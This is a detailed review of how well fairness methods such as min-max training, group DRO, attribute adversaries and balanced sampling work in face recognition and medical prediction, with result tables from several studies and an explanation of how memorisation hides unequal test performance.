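In their other experiment, Cherepanova and colleagues trained networks to recognise people in CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs. Training accuracy is the share of training photographs that the network assigns to the right person. The validation photographs show people who also appear in the training set, while the test photographs show new people. For each validation or test photograph, the network finds the most similar other photograph, and the match is correct if both show the same person.

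The table gives the results for ResNet-18, a network with 18 layers.

| Photographs | Method | Accuracy, men | Accuracy, women | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Baseline | 97.7% | 94.7% | 3.0 |
| Training | Min-max | 78.0% | 78.0% | 0.0 |
| Validation | Baseline | 84.4% | 77.1% | 7.3 |
| Validation | Min-max | 80.5% | 74.6% | 5.9 |
| Test | Baseline | 93.2% | 88.6% | 4.6 |
| Test | Min-max | 93.3% | 89.1% | 4.2 |

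Min-max training worked as intended on the training data, where the losses for men and women converged and their accuracies became equal. But the gap between men and women shrank by only 0.4 points for new people. This problem is called fairness overfitting. Laakom, Chen and colleagues later defined it formally in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2025) and measured it on COMPAS, a set of US criminal records.

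Achieving equality on the training photographs also lowered accuracy by almost 20 points for men and almost 17 for women. On the validation photographs, the gap narrowed by 1.4 points because men lost more accuracy than women, which is levelling down. For new people, however, neither sex lost accuracy and women gained half a point, though min-max training achieved far less than one would expect from the training results.

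The contrast could in principle arise because accuracy was measured in two ways. The training figures come from the network's final naming step and the others from matching photographs. Cherepanova and colleagues tested this explanation for a related method that penalizes unequal losses. They also measured naming accuracy on the validation photographs, found that fairness did not improve there either, and concluded that the problem was overfitting.

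A different method produced an even sharper reversal. Face recognition networks normally learn to keep each person's photographs apart from everyone else's by a fixed margin. Cherepanova and colleagues required a larger margin for women, to make them easier to tell apart. In ResNet-152, a deeper network, this cut the accuracy gap between men and women on validation data from 6.3 to 1.4 points. On new people, accuracy for women fell from 90.7% to 85.7% and the gap grew from 4.2 to 8.1 points, because the network had learned to separate the particular women in its training set.

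### Penalties on the gap

Cherepanova and colleagues also tried methods that aim at the gap itself. The simplest adds the difference in losses to the training objective:

average loss + α × |loss for men − loss for women|

A larger α gives equality more weight in training. Two other penalties replace the difference in losses with a difference in error rates (equalised odds) or in how often the network predicts disease (disparate impact). One set of trials applied each penalty to the training images, and another applied it to held-out images. The reasoning for using held-out images was that the network had not memorised their diagnoses, so any unfairness would show in its predictions.

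| Method on CheXpert | Validation gap | Test AUC, men | Test AUC, women | Test gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.007 | 0.816 | 0.781 | 0.047 |
| Equal loss, training images, α = 100 | 0.005 | 0.847 | 0.843 | 0.028 |
| Equal loss, training images, α = 1000 | 0.009 | 0.794 | 0.767 | 0.069 |
| Equalised odds, training images, α = 1000 | 0.007 | 0.786 | 0.761 | 0.087 |
| Disparate impact, training images, α = 1000 | 0.011 | 0.817 | 0.765 | 0.076 |
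| Equal loss, held-out images | 0.010 | 0.830 | 0.784 | 0.062 |
| Equalised odds, held-out images | 0.009 | 0.772 | 0.720 | 0.091 |
| Disparate impact, held-out images | 0.008 | 0.788 | 0.765 | 0.054 |

Only the equal-loss penalty with α = 100 narrowed the test gap, and a penalty ten times stronger widened it. Most of the narrowing again came from atelectasis, whose AUC rose from 0.637 to 0.863 for men and from 0.570 to 0.855 for women. All these figures come from the same small test set, so the ranking of the methods is as uncertain as the min-max result.

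All the penalties computed on held-out images gave a larger test gap than the baseline. Cherepanova and colleagues suggest that the network may have overfitted the held-out images too, or that the penalties may be poor stand-ins for a difference in AUC. The second explanation fits these results better, because the penalties did not narrow the AUC gap even on the held-out images.

In face recognition, the equal-loss penalty on training photographs could produce a misleadingly small gap between men and women. With α = 0.5, ResNet-18's test gap fell from 4.6 to 4.3 points and the network stayed accurate. With α = 3, the gap was only 1.2 points, but the network recognised 7.1% of men and 5.9% of women. Penalties on held-out photographs did not reliably help. The paper describes fairness as worse in every held-out trial, although its appendix shows the gap narrowing from 4.8 to 4.3 points under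 the mildest penalty.

Cherepanova and colleagues also trained a face network against an attribute adversary. This reduced a second network's accuracy from 97% to no better than chance when it tried to infer a person's sex from the face network's internal features. Applying the adversary's penalty to men's photographs shrank the accuracy gap between men and women from 4.6 to 1.8 points, but accuracy dropped from 94.1% to 87.7% for men and from 89.5% to 85.9% for women. Applying it to women's photographs widened the gap to 8.4 points.

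Deliberately corrupting the training labels of the better-served group worked surprisingly well on faces but gave erratic results on X-rays. Giving 30% of men's photographs the wrong man's name raised ResNet-18's test accuracy for women by 0.8 points and lowered it for men by 0.8 points, which cut the gap between them to 3.0 points. On X-rays, the average test AUC for men was 0.700 with 1% of women's labels flipped and 0.754 with 10% flipped. More corruption should not help, so this is another sign that the X-ray comparisons are unstable.

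### A narrower sex gap and a wider age gap

Reducing the gap between groups for one attribute, such as sex, can widen it for another, such as age. The equal-loss penalty had its largest effect on consolidation, where the gap in test AUC between men and women fell from 0.088 to 0.016. Most of that reduction came from the AUC for men falling from 0.896 to 0.835, while the AUC for women rose by only 0.011. Cherepanova and colleagues then found larger differences between age groups than under the baseline, which they call fairness gerrymandering.

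Moving the decision boundary to help one sex can plausibly change the predictions for a whole cluster of patients who share some other trait, because similar images lie close together inside a network. The X-ray evidence is thin because the 33 images with consolidation leave only a handful of cases in each age group. Results on faces provide some further support. The larger margin for women reduced accuracy on a separate set of photographs by 4.6 points for Asian people and 2.6 points for Indian people.

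### Overfitting as the explanation

Cherepanova and colleagues attribute the problem to the size of modern networks. A network with enough parameters to memorise its training data can look fairer during training than it is, and its decision boundary is flexible enough to meet a fairness goal on those examples without treating new ones more equally. The face results fit this explanation well, but the X-ray baseline looked almost perfectly fair on validation data as well as in training, and memorisation could not have hidden a gap in the validation results.

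The X-ray trial did not test whether min-max training helps a small minority, which is where developers would most want it to help, because 39% of the training images were of women. It also did not include a well-regularised network, so it can't separate the effect of min-max training from the effect of a badly overfitted baseline.

The X-ray tables also give a single figure for each method, with no margin of error. Qian, Pham and colleagues showed why this is risky in *Are My Deep Learning Systems Fair?* (2021). They trained image networks 16 times with the same data, settings and random seed, so the runs differed only because of small variations in how the software carried out the calculations. One measure of bias, the difference between groups in the rate of positive predictions, ranged from 27.3% to 39.9% across the 16 runs of one method. Another method had a lower bias score than its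 baseline in a single run (6.1% against 7.8%) but a higher one on average (8.7% against 7.4%). Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues trained five networks with different seeds for each collection of X-rays, and on 22,274 CheXpert images their average AUC had a 95% confidence interval of only ±0.001.

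## What do larger studies on medical images and patient records find?

The 2021 CheXpert test used 234 test images and one training run per method, too little to tell a small gain from chance. Later studies used far more patients, repeated their training runs and compared more methods. The broadest of them found that min-max training seldom helps the worst-served group more than ordinary training or balanced sampling, on images or hospital records. Some narrower studies report gains, but most of these measured the gap between groups, had few test patients, or had no separate test set.

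### Nine methods on chest X-rays

In 2022, Zhang and colleagues compared ERM with nine fairness methods on CheXpert and on MIMIC-CXR, a collection of chest X-rays from a hospital in Boston. They trained a DenseNet-121 to detect a collapsed lung (pneumothorax), a fracture, or the absence of any disease. They grouped patients by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by age in four bands. They used a sixth of each collection as the test set, about 60,000 images for MIMIC-CXR.

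The simplest of the nine methods are balanced sampling and training a separate model for each group. Group DRO, the adversarial reweighting of Lahoti and colleagues, and Just Train Twice aim to improve predictions for the worst-served patients. Just Train Twice trains one model and then a second, with extra weight on the patients whom the first misclassified, so it needs no record of anyone's group. The methods that aim for equalised odds are an attribute adversary, MeanMatch, MMDMatch and FairALM. MeanMatch penalises differences between a group's average predicted risk and everyone's, and MMDMatch does the same for the whole distribution of predicted risks. FairALM treats equal error rates as a constraint on training.

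The main results concern "No Finding", the label that software assigns when a radiologist's report mentions no disease. Healthy X-rays are the positives here, so a low specificity means that the network labels many ill patients as healthy. Under ERM, the widest gaps were between age groups, and every method did much worse on older patients. At a fixed threshold, the network labelled a larger share of Black patients than of white patients as healthy, both among those who were ill and among those who were healthy. Neither AUC nor calibration differed significantly between the two groups.

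No method significantly beat balanced sampling on any measure. Group DRO did about as well, while Just Train Twice and adversarial reweighting tended to give worse and more poorly calibrated models. Balanced sampling sometimes beat ERM, mainly on AUC. Comparing group DRO only with ERM could therefore lead researchers to attribute a gain to group DRO that balanced sampling alone would produce.

The methods that aim at equalised odds had a worse effect than levelling down, because they harmed even the group they were supposed to help. Zhang and colleagues raised the penalty step by step in three of them, starting from zero, where all three are the same as balanced sampling. No measure of performance improved for any group, apart from rises in recall that always came with a fall in specificity. With a large enough penalty, recall and specificity became equal across ethnic groups, but by then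 the AUC had dropped sharply and calibration had worsened for every group.

For every method, including ERM, the researchers kept the settings that gave the best worst-group AUC on validation patients. The gap-closing methods hardly closed any gaps in the main comparison because versions with a strong penalty had a poor worst-group AUC, so the researchers never selected them. Choosing settings this way also gave the ERM baseline some help from a fairness criterion. All scores depend on the software's labels, which Zhang and colleagues found to be unreliable in their own audit.

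### Ten collections of medical images

Later that year, Zong and colleagues extended the question beyond X-rays with MEDFAIR, a benchmark of ten public collections that include photographs of skin and of the retina, CT scans of the heart and lungs, and MRI scans of the brain. The collections range in size from 110 scans to 370,955 images. The team compared ERM with ten other methods, including group DRO, balanced sampling and three methods designed to remove information about the patient's group from the network. They trained more than 7,000 models, using a fairly small network (ResNet-18) to limit overfitting and three random seeds for each result.

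A method can do well on one collection by luck, so the study ranked all eleven methods on every combination of collection and attribute and tested whether the average ranks differed. No method ranked significantly better than ERM on worst-group AUC, on the gap in AUC between groups, or on overall AUC. The result was the same when the methods were trained on one collection and tested on another of the same type, such as CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR. Some methods that ranked above ERM on the original collection fell below it on the new one.

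This test is a strict check of whether a method is better in general. The benchmark has 20 combinations of collection and attribute, so by the standard formula for the test, two of the eleven methods differ significantly only if their average ranks are about 3.4 places apart. A method that was reliably but only slightly better than ERM would not reach that threshold. Ranks also don't reflect the size of a gain, so a large improvement on one collection counts no more than a tiny one. The finding rules out a large, consistent advantage for group DRO on medical images, but not a small one or one limited to particular kinds of data.

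Stochastic weight averaging densely (SWAD) averages a network's parameters over many training steps and ignores groups. It ranked first on worst-group and overall AUC, both on the original collections and on new ones, but its lead over ERM was not significant. It sometimes widened the gap between groups because it helped the better-served group more. Zong and colleagues suspect that it did well because it assumes nothing about the cause of the unfairness. Balanced sampling, for example, addresses unequal group sizes, but a real collection may also have wrong labels, different disease rates and misleading cues in the images.

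Changing how the final model was chosen made a clearer difference than changing the training. Zong and colleagues trained ERM models with many settings and compared three ways of choosing one. The usual way picks the model with the best overall score, while their "minimax Pareto" rule picks the Pareto-optimal model with the best worst-group AUC. On worst-group AUC, the minimax Pareto rule had an average rank of about 1.5 out of 3, significantly better than about 2.5 for the usual way. Its overall AUC was not significantly lower. Developers can apply the rule to models they have already trained if the validation set has enough patients from every group.

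### A 2026 comparison that scores the gap

More recent work reports better results for group DRO, using a different measure. Kurian and colleagues tested seven methods on two data sets, with six random seeds each. One data set has 82,282 chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, and the task is to detect fluid around the lungs, an enlarged heart and partial lung collapse. The other has 3,300 maps of the thickness of the retina's nerve-fibre layer, and the task is to detect glaucoma. The researchers chose the decision threshold that gave the largest difference between the true positive rate and the false positive rate on the validation set.

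Their gap score compares the lowest and highest rates among the groups:

score = 1 − ½ × (lowest TPR / highest TPR + lowest FPR / highest FPR)

TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates, and a score of 0 means both rates are equal in all groups. The table averages the score over age, race and sex.

| Images | Method | Gap score | Change in AUC from ERM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retina | ERM | 0.354 | (AUC 0.845) |
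| Retina | Group DRO | 0.323 | −0.011 |
| Retina | Attribute adversary | 0.290 | −0.008 |
| Retina | Worst-group penalty | 0.226 | −0.006 |
| Chest X-ray | ERM | 0.254 | (AUC 0.749) |
| Chest X-ray | Group DRO | 0.163 | −0.008 |
| Chest X-ray | Attribute adversary | 0.154 | −0.010 |
| Chest X-ray | Worst-group penalty | 0.127 | −0.007 |

On chest X-rays, group DRO narrowed the gap for all three attributes. The improvement was clearest for sex, where the score fell from 0.112 to 0.062, with standard errors of about 0.01 or less. On the much smaller retinal set, the average improvement was smaller than the standard error of the ERM score, and the score for sex rose slightly, from 0.261 to 0.271.

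Kurian and colleagues devised the worst-group penalty, which differs from min-max training. In each batch, it finds the group whose ill patients have the lowest average predicted risk and the group whose healthy patients have the highest. The two groups can be defined by different traits, such as women and patients over 60. It adds a penalty if the lowest-scoring ill patients in the first group do not score clearly above the highest-scoring healthy patients in the whole batch, and a matching penalty for the healthy patients in the second group. Both penalties are used alongside standard training. On the retinal set, either penalty alone gave a score of about 0.25, compared with 0.226 for both together.

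The gap score can fall without any gain for the worst-served group. Among the invented classifiers from the first section, the original scores 0.375 and variant Y, which finds more ill patients in both groups, scores 0.370. Variant X, which only levels down, scores 0.266, by far the best of the three on this measure. A classifier that flagged every patient would score a perfect 0. Kurian and colleagues report no error rates or AUCs for individual groups in their main comparison, and overall AUC fell under every method, by as much as 0.061 on the retinal set. Their result is therefore compatible with Zhang and colleagues' finding that group DRO does not significantly help the worst group in MIMIC-CXR.

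Two features of the design also limit the comparison. The X-rays come only from patients with at least one of the three conditions, so every patient without fluid around the lungs has an enlarged heart or a partly collapsed lung. The main table also leaves out plain balanced sampling. The closest method in the table is FairBatch, which keeps adjusting the make-up of each batch during training. It scored 0.195 on the X-rays, worse than group DRO.

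### How the groups are drawn, and how often each one appears

Most of these comparisons define groups by one demographic attribute at a time. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) suggests that this choice can determine whether group DRO works. In its experiments, a misleading attribute tended to accompany the disease in the training data but not in the test data. ERM learned to use the attribute as a shortcut, and its AUC fell by 0.10 to 0.25 on the test data. Its accuracy also differed strongly between groups defined by another attribute, and a developer would naturally have protected those groups. Across all four data sets, how much group DRO or resampling changed AUC relative to ERM depended heavily on which groups the method used. A null result for groups defined by sex or race is therefore weak evidence about groups defined by a shortcut, which in a hospital might be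 a scanner type or a chest drain.

*Understanding-informed Bias Mitigation for Fair CMR Segmentation* (Lee, Puyol-Anton and colleagues, 2025) directly compares group DRO with balanced sampling on heart MRI images. The researchers trained networks to outline the heart's chambers and muscle by labeling each pixel, a task called segmentation, rather than to make a diagnosis. They deliberately used a training set of 4,221 white people and only 15 Black people. They scored the outlines by their overlap with an expert's, where 1 is a perfect match.

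| Training method | Median overlap, white | Median overlap, Black |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.896 | 0.846 |
| Balanced sampling | 0.894 | 0.891 |
| Fixed weights by group size | 0.891 | 0.831 |
| Group DRO | 0.893 | 0.865 |
| Group DRO with balanced sampling | 0.889 | 0.881 |

Group DRO helped the Black group, but balanced sampling helped it more than twice as much, and combining the two did slightly worse than balanced sampling alone. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because Lee and colleagues had to use a different loss for group DRO. It needs a loss for each image, and the usual loss for outlines depends on the whole batch. Surprisingly, repeating the same 15 people so often did not lead to overfitting, possibly because each scan has thousands of labelled pixels, whereas a diagnostic classifier may have only one label per patient.

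The advantage of balanced sampling did not carry over to 84 patients at a London hospital. The standard network scored almost the same there for white (0.886) and Black (0.879) patients, and balanced sampling lowered the score for Black patients to 0.872. Lee and colleagues did not report group DRO results for these patients.

### Five prediction tasks on hospital records

Pfohl and colleagues (2022) ran the most thorough test on patient records. For 212,140 adults admitted to Stanford's hospitals, they predicted at admission whether a patient would die in hospital, stay at least seven days, or return within 30 days. They also predicted death in intensive care from the first 48 hours of measurements, using data on 21,139 patients from a Boston hospital (the MIMIC-III database) and 30,680 from intensive care units across the United States (eICU). For each task, they grouped patients by age,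 by sex, and by race and ethnicity.

The baseline was ERM trained on all patients together, with settings chosen by average loss. The study compared it with training a separate model for each group, balanced sampling, choosing settings by worst-group loss or AUC, and five forms of group DRO. These weight the groups by plain loss, by AUC, by a loss corrected for group size (in two ways), or by a loss corrected for how common the outcome is. The test set was a quarter of the patients, and the confidence intervals came from resampling it 1,000 times.

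The ERM model predicted deaths among Stanford patients with an overall AUC of 0.827. White patients had the lowest AUC of any racial or ethnic group (0.80), although they made up more than half of the cohort. The AUC was 0.82 for Black patients and 0.84 for each of the other three groups. It was higher for women (0.85) than for men (0.78). By age, it was highest for patients between 30 and 45 (0.89) and lowest for the youngest and oldest groups (0.73 for both).

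None of the five versions of group DRO improved on ERM for these deaths in worst-group AUC, loss or calibration. One group improved slightly: among patients aged 75 to 90, calibration error (the average distance between predicted and observed risk) fell by 0.0037 from 0.0068. The five versions performed alike when groups were defined by sex or race. When groups were defined by age, they made results worse, especially for younger patients, whose AUC fell and whose loss and calibration error rose. A group's loss depends largely on how common death is in that group, so weights based on the plain loss favour older patients. The version that corrects for this worsened results the least, and the version that sets weights by AUC worsened them the most.

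The other methods also had few successes:

- Balanced sampling roughly halved the calibration error for Black patients, from 0.0065 by 0.0035.
- Separate models lowered the calibration error for patients under 45 by about 0.003.
- Choosing settings by worst-group AUC raised the overall AUC by about 0.007 but did not raise the worst group's. It also made overall calibration worse.

The last result seems to conflict with MEDFAIR, where choosing models by worst-group AUC was the only step that reliably helped the worst group. The two studies differ in their data, networks and tests, and neither explains the contrast. The models trained on patient records may have varied less from one setting to another, which would make the choice between them matter less.

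In the other four tasks, pooled ERM again did best with few exceptions. Separate models and some forms of group DRO improved overall calibration when predicting long stays, but did not lower the loss. No method improved the prediction of readmissions. In both intensive-care databases, ERM did best overall, for the worst group and for each group separately. Across the study, the simpler alternatives usually did better than group DRO and needed less tuning.

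Pfohl and colleagues used large data sets and flexible models, and they caution that benefits might appear with simpler models, smaller cohorts or extreme imbalance between groups. The heart-scan result fits that last possibility, although balanced sampling gave the largest gain there. Pfohl and colleagues also considered only one attribute at a time, which can hide poor performance for a combination such as older Black women.

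Some groups were too small to reveal a modest effect. Only 0.69% of Stanford patients aged 18 to 30 died in hospital, or about 40 patients in the test set. The confidence interval of the AUC for this group ran from 0.64 to 0.80, so a gain or loss of 0.03 would have gone unnoticed.

The design may also have put group DRO at a disadvantage. The researchers tuned network size, learning rate and dropout (which limits overfitting by switching off random units during training) for ERM, then reused the best settings for group DRO. They tuned group DRO's own step size, sampling and stopping rule. But if group DRO needs stronger protection against overfitting than ERM does, this search would not have found the right settings.

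### Prostate cancer: a gain for Black patients

The best result for group DRO on patient records since then comes from Do, Ranganath and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Disparities in Prostate Cancer Survival Prediction Through Fairness‐Aware Machine Learning Models*. They predicted survival after prostate removal in 418,968 US patients, of whom 78.5% were white and 13.2% Black. An earlier study of the same question treated survival as a yes-or-no outcome and found that neither race-balanced data nor separate models helped the worse-served groups.

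Do and colleagues instead trained a network on the order in which patients died. For each death, the loss compares the patient's risk score with the scores of everyone still under observation then, and it is low if the patient who died had one of the highest scores. Their version of group DRO includes the whole cohort as an extra "group" to keep overall performance from falling too far. They use no attribute adversary and do not give the model race as an input.

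They measured ranking by the C-index, the survival counterpart of the AUC. It is the probability that, of two patients, the one with the higher predicted risk dies first. The cross-group version pairs a patient in the group with one outside it, and the within-group version pairs two patients in the group.

| Patients | Cross-group, standard | Cross-group, group DRO | Within-group, standard | Within-group, group DRO |
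|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.699 | 0.693 | 0.690 | 0.688 |
| Black | 0.678 | 0.696 | 0.681 | 0.693 |
| Hispanic | 0.689 | 0.697 | 0.685 | 0.687 |
| Asian | 0.696 | 0.707 | 0.667 | 0.668 |
| Other | 0.686 | 0.692 | 0.676 | 0.688 |

Whether the worst-off group benefited depends on which of the two measures is used to identify it. On the cross-group measure, which Do and colleagues treat as the main one, the lowest value rose from 0.678 to 0.692, so this is not levelling down, although the value for white patients fell by 0.006. Black patients also gained on the within-group measure, but Asian patients have the lowest value there, and it did not change.

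Group DRO also corrected the standard model's underestimate of risk for Black patients in the high-risk category. Among the quarter of patients whom the standard model rated as highest risk, Black patients survived for less time than the others. With group DRO, survival in this category no longer differed significantly by race. A hospital that reserved extra care for high-risk patients would have treated Black patients more fairly by using the group DRO model.

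These results call for caution because Do and colleagues describe no separate test set. They trained on 80% of the patients and used the other 20%, the validation set, to decide when to stop. The sample sizes beside their results are those of the whole cohort, so the scores may include patients from the training set. Memorisation is unlikely to explain the gain, since the network is only 32 units wide and there are more than 400,000 patients, but they did not measure how well the gain holds up on new patients.

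The predicted survival probabilities are also poor in absolute terms. Their Brier score (mean squared error) was 0.287 for both models, worse than the 0.25 a model would get by giving every patient a 50% chance of survival at all times. The ranking of patients may be useful, but the probabilities are not accurate enough to quote to a patient.

### Dialysis: an adversary that does not look at groups

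Blood pressure often falls dangerously during dialysis, and a model that predicts the fall half an hour ahead gives nurses time to act. Kim, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-Session recurrence in intradialytic hypotension prediction*, built such models from 12,767 sessions at a South Korean hospital. After one fall, further falls in the same session were much more likely. Depending on the definition of a fall, 0.7% to 10.4% of readings up to and including the first fall met the criteria, compared with 11.7% to 65.7% of later readings. Giving the model details of earlier falls therefore raised its overall AUC, but it could widen the gap between sessions that began with a systolic pressure above 150 mmHg and those that began below it.

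To narrow this gap they used an unusual form of adversarial training. The adversary is trained to predict from the network's internal features whether a fall is a recurrence, and the main model is trained to make this difficult. The adversary does not set group weights, as in min-max training, or predict which blood-pressure group a session belongs to. They reasoned that patients who fall often also have many recurrences, and that the model might otherwise specialise in them.

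The table gives the AUC for each blood-pressure group without and then with the adversary.

| What counts as a fall | Details of earlier falls | Higher starting pressure | Lower starting pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure below a fixed limit | No | 0.754 → 0.805 | 0.843 → 0.799 |
| Pressure below a fixed limit | Yes | 0.850 → 0.857 | 0.888 → 0.861 |
| Large drop from the start | No | 0.871 → 0.863 | 0.836 → 0.830 |
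| Large drop from the start | Yes | 0.888 → 0.877 | 0.657 → 0.709 |

The gap narrowed in all four rows, but in different ways. In the top row, the worse-served group gained 0.051 and the other lost 0.044. In the second, about four-fifths of the narrowing came from losses in the better-served group. In the third, both groups lost. In the bottom row, the worse-served group gained 0.052, but this recovered only part of what the group had lost when the added details cut its AUC from 0.836 to 0.657. Without those details, the model's AUC for this group was almost the same with the adversary (0.830) as without it (0.836), and far higher than that of either model that used them. Overall AUC fell in every row, by 0.017 to 0.037.

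The test set had 2,588 sessions from only 14 patients. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that confidence intervals computed over sessions are probably too narrow, because sessions from the same patient resemble each other. Each blood-pressure group included only a few patients, so the data cannot show that the gains would recur in others.

### COVID-19 in four hospital trusts

Yang, Soltan and colleagues (2023), in *An adversarial training framework for mitigating algorithmic biases in clinical machine learning*, used a standard attribute adversary to train a model that predicts from blood tests and vital signs whether a patient arriving at an emergency department has COVID-19. The adversary tries to infer the patient's ethnicity, and the aim is equalised odds. They trained on 115,658 visits to Oxford's hospitals, 701 of them by patients with COVID-19, and tested on later Oxford patients and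 on three other English hospital trusts.

They summarised fairness as the standard deviation of the true positive rate across ethnic groups, and did the same for the false positive rate.

| Hospital trust | Patients | True positive rates, standard | True positive rates, adversary | False positive rates, standard | False positive rates, adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | 22,857 | 0.039 | 0.022 | 0.057 | 0.054 |
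| Portsmouth | 37,896 | 0.049 | 0.048 | 0.036 | 0.036 |
| Birmingham | 10,293 | 0.099 | 0.098 | 0.051 | 0.039 |
| Bedfordshire | 1,177 | 0.096 | 0.095 | 0.104 | 0.097 |

The spread in true positive rates fell by almost half in Oxford, where the training data came from, but by only 0.001 at each of the other trusts. Outside Oxford, the clearest improvement was in Birmingham's false positive rates. AUC stayed within about 0.01 of the standard model's at every trust. The attribute adversary in the 2019 heart-disease study by Pfohl, Marafino and colleagues reduced AUC much more, but it also had a larger effect on fairness.

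Even the Oxford improvement is uncertain because some groups were very small. The test set had only 51 Chinese patients. If they had COVID-19 as often as the other patients, four or five of them were infected, and changing the prediction for one of those would move the group's true positive rate by at least 20 percentage points. In their main results, Yang and colleagues report the spread between groups but not each group's rates, so readers can't tell from them whether the worst-served group gained or the better-served ones lost.

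In a second experiment, the adversary was trained to predict the patient's hospital trust instead of their ethnicity. The spread in true positive rates between trusts fell from 0.020 to 0.017, and the AUC fell from 0.905 to 0.902. The test patients were new but came from the same four trusts as the training data, so the experiment doesn't show how the model would perform at other trusts.

### The results by comparator, metric and test patients

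| Study | Method | Comparator | Metric | Test patients | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Group DRO | Balanced sampling | Worst group | Same hospital | No significant gain |
| Zhang and colleagues | Attribute adversary and gap penalties | Balanced sampling | Gap | Same hospital | Gap closed, every group worse |
| Lee and colleagues | Group DRO | Balanced sampling | Worst group | Same collection | Worse than balanced sampling |
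| Zong and colleagues | Group DRO and nine others | ERM | Worst group and gap | Same and other collections | No significant gain |
| Pfohl and colleagues | Five forms of group DRO | ERM | Worst group | Same databases | Almost no gain, some harm |
| Do and colleagues | Group DRO | ERM | Worst group | No separate test set | Gain, small loss for white patients |
| Kurian and colleagues | Group DRO and attribute adversary | ERM | Gap | Same collections | Smaller gap, slightly lower AUC |
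| Yang and colleagues | Attribute adversary | ERM | Gap | Same trust and three others | Smaller gap, mostly at the home trust |
| Kim and colleagues | Adversary on recurrence | ERM | Gap and worst group | 14 patients, same hospital | Smaller gap, mixed for the worst group |

All the favourable results come from comparisons with ERM. When researchers compared group DRO with balanced sampling, group DRO performed equally well or worse. Balanced sampling might have produced some of the reported gains with less effort, though the earlier failure of race-balanced data in prostate cancer suggests it would not always do so.

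The results depend almost as much on the choice of metric. Attribute adversaries and gap penalties usually narrow the gap between groups, as intended, but the studies that also report each group's performance show that the better-served group often does worse as a result, and sometimes every group does. Gains for the worst-served group are rarer. Of the studies that find one, the prostate study has the largest cohort. On heart scans, group DRO also improves the worst-served group's results over standard training when a group is almost absent from the data.

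Few researchers have tested these methods on patients from places not in the training data. The attribute adversary's effect on true positive rates nearly disappeared outside Oxford, and balanced sampling of heart scans stopped helping in London. Only Zong and colleagues have tested group DRO this way, and it did not significantly beat ERM in that test either.

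## How can equal training losses hide unequal test results?

Min-max training acts only on the losses of patients in the training set. A large neural network can often bring all of those losses close to zero. Training then has almost no loss left to reduce in any group, even though the model's performance on new patients still differs widely between groups. This is a common explanation for group DRO doing no better than ERM. Experiments on photographs support it well, but the medical evidence supports it only in part.

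### Memorising the training set

A network memorises a patient when it gets that patient's diagnosis right from details that no other patient shares, such as the exact outline of their ribs, instead of from signs of the disease. A network with millions of parameters can do this for most of a training set. *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks* (Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from CheXpert. For consolidation, the standard network reached an AUC of 0.996 on the training images of both sexes but only about 0.68 on validation images. It memorised less for fluid around the lungs, with AUCs of about 0.94 in training and 0.85 in validation.

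Once a network fits nearly every training patient, ERM and min-max training share a solution, because a network with zero loss on every patient minimises both the average loss and the largest group loss. Even when the average loss is slightly above zero, it limits each group's loss. A group that makes up a share p of the training patients contributes p times its loss to the average, so its loss is at most the average divided by p. If group B supplies 100 of 1,100 patients and the average loss is 0.001, group B's loss is at most 0.011.

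Changing the group weights then has little effect on training. In group DRO with a step size of 1, a loss of 0.011 raises a group's weight by about 1% per update. Many updates can still give group B a large weight, but that weight multiplies a loss already close to zero, so the network's parameters hardly move.

### Training loss plus generalisation gap

Rearranging the definition of the generalisation gap gives, for each group g:

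test loss of g = training loss of g + generalisation gap of g

The table compares three versions of a classifier, each trained on 1,000 patients in group A and 100 in group B. The numbers are again invented. Version S has memorised its training patients. The developers of T and U prevented this.

| Version | Group | Training loss | Generalisation gap | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | A | 0.01 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
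| S | B | 0.01 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| T | A | 0.28 | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| T | B | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.45 |
| U | A | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| U | B | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.39 |

S and T each have equal training losses across groups, so both look perfectly fair on the training data, but both do worse for group B on new patients. Min-max training ranks S first, T second and U last, because their largest group losses in training are 0.01, 0.28 and 0.32. Their largest group losses on the test data are 0.60, 0.45 and 0.39, so the test ranking is the reverse.

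Developers can therefore improve the worst test result in two ways. They can shrink the gaps by preventing memorisation (the step from S to T), and they can train the group with the larger remaining gap to a lower loss (the step from T to U).

### Birds, faces and sentences

Sagawa and colleagues tried both remedies in 2019, on three tasks in which a misleading cue usually accompanies the right answer. They defined each group by one value of the cue and one right answer. For *Waterbirds*, they cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of water or land. In training, 95% of waterbirds appeared on water and 95% of landbirds on land, and only 56 of the 4,795 images showed a waterbird on land. The CelebA task is to decide whether a person's hair is blond, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs show blond men. In the language task, MultiNLI, words such as "never"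 usually accompany a contradiction.

The researchers started from networks that others had already trained on general data: ResNet-50 for images and BERT for text. They compared three ways of training them:

- Standard training ran until the network fitted the training data, which took 300 passes over Waterbirds, 50 over CelebA and 20 over MultiNLI.
- A strong L2 penalty added λ times the sum of the squared parameters to the loss, which makes it costly to fit individual examples. They raised λ from the usual 0.0001 to 1 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA.
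- Early stopping ended training after one pass over the photographs or three over the sentences.

The table gives the accuracy for the worst group.

| Task | Training | ERM, training data | ERM, test data | Group DRO, training data | Group DRO, test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Standard | 99.9% | 41.1% | 100.0% | 41.1% |
| CelebA | Strong penalty | 40.4% | 37.8% | 93.4% | 86.7% |
| CelebA | Early stopping | 14.2% | 25.0% | 85.1% | 88.3% |
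| Waterbirds | Standard | 100.0% | 60.0% | 100.0% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds | Strong penalty | 35.7% | 21.3% | 97.5% | 84.6% |
| Waterbirds | Early stopping | 7.1% | 6.7% | 74.2% | 86.0% |
| MultiNLI | Standard | 99.9% | 65.7% | 99.0% | 66.4% |
| MultiNLI | Early stopping | 78.6% | 66.0% | 83.3% | 77.7% |

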